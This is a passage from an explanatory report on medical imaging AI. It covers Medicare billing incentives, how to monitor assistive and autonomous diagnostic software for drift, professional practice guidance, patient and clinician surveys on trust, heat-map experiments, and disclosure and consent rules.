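Medicare pays 54% more when software interprets the photographs than when a remote physician does. For 500 examinations a year, that is about $23,400 instead of $15,200, though the first sum has to cover the software and the second the physician's reading. The clinic earns the fee for the examination whether or not a patient with a positive result ever sees a specialist.

The billing rules also discourage a second reading. A clinic generally cannot bill for both a clinician's reading (92228) and the software's (92229) for the same patient on the same day. If it wanted an ophthalmologist to check some of the software's negative results that day, it would usually have to pay for those readings itself.

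Assistive radiology software rarely earns a separate fee. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), Medicare typically treats it as part of the cost of the scan, even if the software improves the diagnosis and the radiologist spends extra time checking its output. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to buy software that speeds up reading, but little reason to pay for the slower, more careful use that would catch its errors. One exception was in Medicare's proposed fees for 2026, which included a fee for an augmentative analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries, according to AAPC's *Identify CCTA Code With AI Analysis in 2026 MPFS Proposed Rule*.

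Medicare's payments for mammography CAD helped it spread without a clear benefit to patients, and a separate fee for every assistive tool would repeat that problem. The college proposes linking payment to measured improvements in care. That would be a better incentive, but someone would have to measure how the software performs after a hospital buys it.

### Why performance changes

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use. It asked about useful measures, data sources, signs that a product needs closer attention and what to do when performance falls. The request created no new duties for manufacturers or hospitals.

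The American College of Radiology (2025) described several ways results can change even if the software does not. A hospital may buy a new scanner, alter its imaging protocol or acquire a clinic with different patients. If someone renames a type of examination, those scans may no longer reach the software. Tired radiologists facing many alerts may also override more of them or accept them too easily.

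A change of patients alone can make radiologists lose trust in diagnostic software, because a larger share of its alerts is false where the disease is rarer. If a hospital extends its pulmonary embolism software from emergency patients to outpatients, who are less likely to have clots, radiologists may conclude that the software has got worse and start to ignore it, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

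### Checking an assistive tool

In an assistive workflow, a human gives an opinion on every case, and monitoring software can compare it with the tool's result. The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, collects the tool's outputs and the radiologists' final reports, and uses a language model to identify from each report whether the radiologist found the condition. A hospital can track how often the tool and its radiologists agree over time, compare that rate with other sites, and review the cases where they disagree. According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, the registry covers uses such as detecting brain haemorrhage and pulmonary embolism and assessing breast density.

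For example, a hospital runs software on 1,000 head scans. The software flags 110 for bleeding, and the radiologists report bleeding in 98, including 88 that the software flagged. A reviewer then needs to look at only 32 scans, the 22 that only the software flagged and the 10 in which only the radiologists reported bleeding.

This comparison treats the radiologist's report as the truth, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as agreement. It can also make the software look better as radiologists become less careful. The software found 88 of the 98 bleeds in the reports, a sensitivity of 90%. If the radiologists started to rely on it and overlooked 5 of the 10 bleeds it misses, their reports would mention only 93 bleeds, and the software's apparent sensitivity would rise to 95%, although patients would be worse off.

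A hospital could avoid this by recording the radiologist's opinion before the software's result appears, but that would not help with every product. The American College of Radiology points out that a radiologist often can't verify a complex measurement without a lot of extra work, and that only the patient's later history can confirm a risk score.

### Checking an autonomous tool

When autonomous software screens patients for eye disease, a specialist usually examines only the patients it refers. If specialists send their findings back, the clinic can count false alarms. To count the cases the software missed, the clinic has to pay someone to re-read a sample of the negative results or wait to see which patients turn out to have the disease.

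Detecting a fall in sensitivity by re-reading negative photographs takes a large sample. With IDx-DR's trial accuracy and a disease prevalence of 10%, about 16 in every 1,000 negative results are wrong. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points, about 27 would be. A specialist who re-read 200 negative photographs would expect to find three misses before the fall and five or six after it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 photographs the change would usually show, but even the health centre that reached 95 examinations a month would need about a year to collect that many. Small clinics would have to pool their results, probably through the manufacturer.

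Checking mammography software is harder still, because at the rate in the German study an expert would have to re-read about 5,800 "normal" examinations to find one cancer. A screening programme can instead link its results to a cancer registry and count interval cancers, but those may take two years to appear. Vara's ATMON monitors earlier, indirect signs, such as a shift in the software's scores. A manufacturer can also run a fixed set of test images through the software every month, which would reveal a faulty update but not a clinic whose photographs have become blurred.

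Adverse-event reports cannot replace this work. The FDA's database page for retinal diagnostic software listed only one report. If these products examined 50,000 people a year, 10% of whom had the disease, and missed 13% of those cases, they would miss 650 cases a year. Most would be errors that the FDA expected when it authorised the products, and neither the clinic nor the patient would know about them at the time. A recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, also depends on someone noticing a fault and tracing it to the software.

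### The ACR–SIIM practice parameter

In 2026 the ACR adopted its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a set of professional recommendations written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It covers how an imaging facility should choose software, test it on arrival, monitor it for drift and oversee its use, according to DI Europe. The recommendations are not law, but a lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful hospital does, especially against a hospital that had never checked its software.

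The ACR's reply to the FDA describes what such checks might involve. Some institutions test the software for three to six months before full use, first on past cases with known answers and then on a limited number of current patients. If performance later falls, the hospital can notify the vendor, audit a sample of cases, and return to an earlier version or suspend the software.

These plans rely on a "qualified end-user". In its 2026 comments to the US health department, the American College of Radiology (ACR) defined this as someone who could perform the same service without the AI and can therefore help reduce its risks. The AMA's "qualified human" is similar but must be a licensed physician. A radiologist using CADe software on chest X-rays meets the ACR's definition, but a family doctor using an autonomous retinal camera does not.

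The clinics that already use autonomous tools are the least able to follow this model of monitoring. They have no specialist to notice a run of odd results, and the uses that DI Europe lists for Assess-AI do not include diabetic retinopathy. A primary care clinic must rely on the manufacturer's monitoring or send photographs to an outside expert. A manufacturer that has accepted liability for misses has a strong reason to look for them, but doing so would also produce evidence that patients could use against it.

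## What do patients and clinicians trust each kind to do?

Researchers often ask people whether they trust medical software, but what people say (stated trust) can differ from what they do (reliance). Someone may say that a doctor must read every image, then accept a result from software because it is ready the same day. Trust is warranted if people follow the software where it is usually right and check it where it is often wrong. The pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured reliance but could not show whether it was warranted.

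### Software alone or with a clinician

Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed 518 patients at a Dallas screening clinic. Only 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone, while 71.0% preferred it as a second reader. About 15% of the clinic's screening patients took part, and three-quarters of participants knew little or nothing about AI.

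If AI found something abnormal, 88.9% of these patients wanted a radiologist to check it before they booked another examination, while 51.3% wanted AI to check a radiologist's abnormal finding. Although they did not want AI to read mammograms alone, 92.6% would probably or definitely come back for tests if AI read the mammogram as abnormal and the radiologist read it as normal, almost as many as in the opposite case (94.2%).

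Two larger surveys found a similar pattern. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic, half of whom had come about a symptom.

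| Survey | Software with a clinician | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ozcan, United States | 71.0% prefer AI as a second reader | 4.4% are comfortable with it |
| Busch, 43 countries | 72.9% want a joint diagnosis, with the physician deciding | 4.4% prefer it |
| Singh, Ireland | 61% agree to it | 10.4% agree to it |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a patient can agree to an arrangement without preferring it. All three surveys also relied on volunteers in clinics and hospitals, where people already had access to a doctor.

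In a later Dallas survey of 924 patients, 6.6% supported AI as the sole reader, according to UT Southwestern's *Most patients support AI to help read mammograms with doctor oversight* (2026). The dates in HealthDay's *Most women support AI assistance in mammogram interpretation* (2026) suggest that this survey includes Ozcan's patients, so it is not an independent confirmation.

Attitudes also vary between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes strong support in a Swedish study, even for fully autonomous reading, and weaker support in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy. Most of the women interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI.

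### Accuracy and waiting time

In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly people hold their preferences, which a yes-or-no question can't show. They asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose repeatedly between two imaginary programmes that differed in the role and accuracy of the AI, the waiting time for results, and other features. They then used a statistical model to give each feature a weight. Dividing an unwelcome feature's weight by the weight of one day's wait (0.030) gives the number of days sooner that results would have to arrive to make up for that feature.

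| Role of AI, compared with two specialists who both see its results | Weight | Results needed sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one specialist | −0.300 | 10 days |
| AI clears very-low-risk mammograms and specialists read the rest | −0.628 | 21 days |
| AI reads every mammogram alone | −1.153 | 39 days |

Australian women wait about 14 days for results, so even immediate results could not persuade the average respondent to accept either of the last two options. The middle option resembles the use Vara has a European certificate for, but respondents disliked it more than having AI replace one of two readers.

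Greater accuracy can offset some of this dislike. Each extra percentage point of radiologists whom the AI outperformed added 0.022, so an AI that outperformed all radiologists rather than 75% of them would gain 0.55. That is more than the penalty for losing one specialist, slightly less than the penalty for automatically clearing low-risk mammograms, and about half the penalty for using AI alone.

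These averages combine groups with very different views. For 40% of respondents, accuracy mattered most, and whether AI read alone made no significant difference to their choices. Another 42% strongly opposed AI reading alone. The remaining 18% cared most about who owned the software and whether its training data represented all women.

Other studies disagree about how much accuracy can change people's minds. In Ireland, 66.1% of Singh's patients preferred a radiologist even if AI was more accurate. But in Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, 181 people ranked ways of deciding whether an eye needed more treatment. Whether a person or AI read the scan first accounted for only 11% of their preferences, compared with 34% for the error rate and 34% for having a second check. They were almost as willing to have AI do the second check as a person.

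The wording may explain part of the difference. Clinton and colleagues gave specific error rates of 5, 10 or 20%, while the Irish patients had to imagine how much more accurate the AI was. The British respondents were also self-selected newsletter readers, and fewer than half of those who started the survey finished it. Still, the result suggests that some people who ask for a doctor mainly want a second check.

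People who say they know more about AI are not consistently more accepting of it. In Dallas, they were about twice as likely to agree to its use, but in Clinton's survey, those who claimed to know the most valued an AI checker less.

### After people have tried it

Patients who have used autonomous eye screening tend to view it more favourably than people who only imagine using it. For *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 298 Danish patients with type 2 diabetes straight after an examination at their general practice. Staff had told them that only the software would assess the photographs. Of these patients, 58% accepted future screening this way and 9% did not. Only 20% accepted future screening by an ophthalmologist, while 36% did not.

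The same patients still had doubts about the software. About 44% thought an ophthalmologist would detect more, and 40% thought AI should only double-check. Krogh and colleagues suggest that convenience may explain the apparent contradiction, since going to their familiar practice saved patients a trip to the eye clinic. Most patients also knew that an ophthalmologist would examine them later as part of the study, which made it easier to accept the software's result.

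*Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, a 2018 pilot study of 96 patients, found that 78% preferred automated screening to human grading after trying the software. But the software gave results on the spot, while the human graders took up to two weeks, so patients may have preferred it for its speed.

Without that experience, many patients say they would rather wait for a human. Ozcan's team found that 57% would wait several hours to a few days for a radiologist's review, while 20% wanted immediate AI results. Willis, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, found that 44% of 1,577 patients in the English diabetic eye screening programme preferred human-led screening even if it took longer. Yet 67% were comfortable with AI-assisted assessment, which the survey had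 described as a triage aid, not a full replacement for human graders.

None of these surveys asked people to choose between software and no examination, the choice many patients with diabetes face. In the ACCESS trial, same-day examinations with the software reached far more young patients than referral did. But poor access to care does not automatically make people welcome AI. Patients at the Dallas hospital for uninsured people were less likely to accept it than those at the university hospital, though the difference disappeared after researchers adjusted for age, education, income and race.

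Surveys may also exaggerate how many people would stay away. Pearce and colleagues predicted that replacing one of two human readers with AI would cut attendance by 5.3% among women who had been screened before. They also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. But women who join a trial may be unusually willing to accept AI, and in most of these trials a radiologist still read every mammogram.

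### What clinicians would hand over

Breast radiologists are more willing than patients to let AI replace one of the two human readers of a mammogram, but few would let it replace both. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* surveyed 47 breast radiologists in Sweden, and 81% were positive or somewhat positive about AI-supported screening. When asked how to use it, 45% preferred to replace one of the two readers and 30% preferred to add AI to both. Another 13% wanted it as a triage tool, and 4% as a stand-alone reader. Radiologists who struggled to find time to read mammograms were more positive, so the survey's answers may partly reflect workload.

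Staff in the English eye-screening programme made a similar distinction. Of the 262 whom Willis and colleagues surveyed, 71% thought AI could replace part of human grading, and the same share rejected full replacement. Staff were less likely than patients to expect AI to work equally well across ages and ethnic groups (32% compared with 58%). Many of these staff grade images for a living, so they know how grading can go wrong but also have jobs to protect.

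Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues published a choice experiment in 2020 with 91 primary care clinicians in the United States. The clinicians cared most about sensitivity, and 76% would accept AI that filtered out probably normal mammograms without a radiologist's confirmation. Primary care clinicians already depend on someone else to read the images they order, which may make it easier for them to accept a reading by software.

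### What a display lets the clinician check

Clinicians using an assistive tool can compare its output with the image. A mark shows where to look but not why, and a score of 35 out of 100 is hard to use unless the clinician knows how often findings with that score turn out to be cancer. *AI in breast screening mammography* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed British screening readers and asked them to rank output formats, including a plain opinion, a score and a percentage.

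A heat map colours the parts of the image that most affected the software's result. A common method works in four steps:

1. The neural network turns the image into a set of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a rounded edge, appears in each part of the image.
2. The method calculates how much the score for a disease would rise or fall if a pattern were slightly stronger. This gives each grid a weight.
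3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result over the original image and colours the high values red.

Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.8 and −0.2, and their strengths in one square are 3 and 1. The square's value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. If the grid is 7 squares wide and the chest X-ray covers 35 centimetres, each square is 5 centimetres across. Such a map can mark part of a lung but can't outline a one-centimetre nodule.

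A heat map can look convincing even when the software's answer is wrong, because it shows which parts of the image the software relied on, not whether it interpreted them correctly. If the software mistakes an old scar for a tumour, the map will highlight the scar just as it would a real tumour. If the software misses a tumour, the map may show nothing there. Some methods are also poor guides to how the software works. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that certain methods produce much the same map even after researchers replace the network's learned values with random ones. Hanhart and colleagues therefore treat heat maps as only a partial solution to the difficulty of understanding neural networks.

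Experiments suggest that heat maps do little to help clinicians notice errors. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested them with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from records and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI and changed with AI as shown in the table.

| Software | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
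| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The maps were supposed to expose the biased software by showing that it relied on irrelevant features. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the important area highlighted, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. Highlighting made good advice more persuasive. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, so neither display protected them from bad advice.

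Patients nonetheless value explanations. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 70.2% preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one they could not follow. That preference is reasonable if explanations help people catch mistakes, but the two experiments give little reason to think heat maps do.

### Trusting a result nobody can inspect

A family doctor who receives "more than mild retinopathy not detected" has even less to check. A heat map would not help a doctor who can't read retinal photographs. The doctor can still find out whether the software is suitable for this patient and this camera, how often its negative results are wrong, and whether anyone re-reads a sample of them. Trust in an autonomous tool has to rest on this kind of evidence about the whole system, because the doctor has almost no way to tell whether an individual result is correct.

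Patients ask for much the same evidence. People with diabetes told Willis and colleagues that, before the English programme adopted AI, they would most want to know whether it would work for everyone, what data supported it, how it had performed in other countries, whether their details would stay private and whether anyone would give a second opinion. Over 70% were concerned about quality checks and about who would answer for errors.

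### Should patients be told, and may they ask for a human?

Most patients want to know when software reads their images. In Ozcan's survey, 74.1% thought clinics should ask for consent before using AI on a mammogram. UT Southwestern tells patients in its general consent wording that AI may assist the radiologist. That wording describes an assistive tool reasonably well, but it would mislead a patient whose image no radiologist would read.

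Patients can't be relied on to know who or what read their photographs. Human graders read them in the English eye-screening programme, yet 28% of respondents to Willis's survey did not know who had reviewed theirs, and 12% believed that AI had taken part. Where software does the reading, the result letter could say so plainly, and add that the software looked for one disease and that new symptoms need an examination.

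Clinics do not tell patients about every machine that analyses a blood sample, but this is a weak argument against disclosing the use of imaging software while most patients expect a doctor to read their images. A more serious objection is that a prominent warning could frighten people away from a test that would help them. However, hiding the software's role could damage trust more if patients found out later. Programmes could test how different wordings affect attendance before adopting one.

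The law on disclosing AI use to patients is patchy. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but ordinary diagnostic imaging is not on the list of systems this duty covers.

European data protection law may matter more. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is based on the person's explicit consent, they can ask for human intervention. A screening programme might argue that a "normal" letter is only information, but a woman whose cancer was missed could reply that the letter was a decision not to test her further.

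Telling patients about the software takes little time, but offering a human reading takes more of radiologists' time. In the earlier example of 100 mammograms, letting software report 57 alone while two radiologists read the rest required 86 human readings. If a fifth of the women whose mammograms the software would clear asked for the usual two radiologists, the total would rise to about 109. That is more than the 100 readings needed if one radiologist and the software read every mammogram. The saving over that simpler arrangement disappears once about one in eight of these women opts out.

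A programme could charge for the human reading or make people wait longer for it, but then patients with little money or urgent worries would have less of a choice. In eye screening, the clinic may have no one who can read the photographs, so the alternative to software is a referral that many patients never complete. A human reading is not necessarily more accurate than the software's. Patients who ask for one should learn how its error rate and waiting time compare with the software's, and whether the reader will see the software's answer first.
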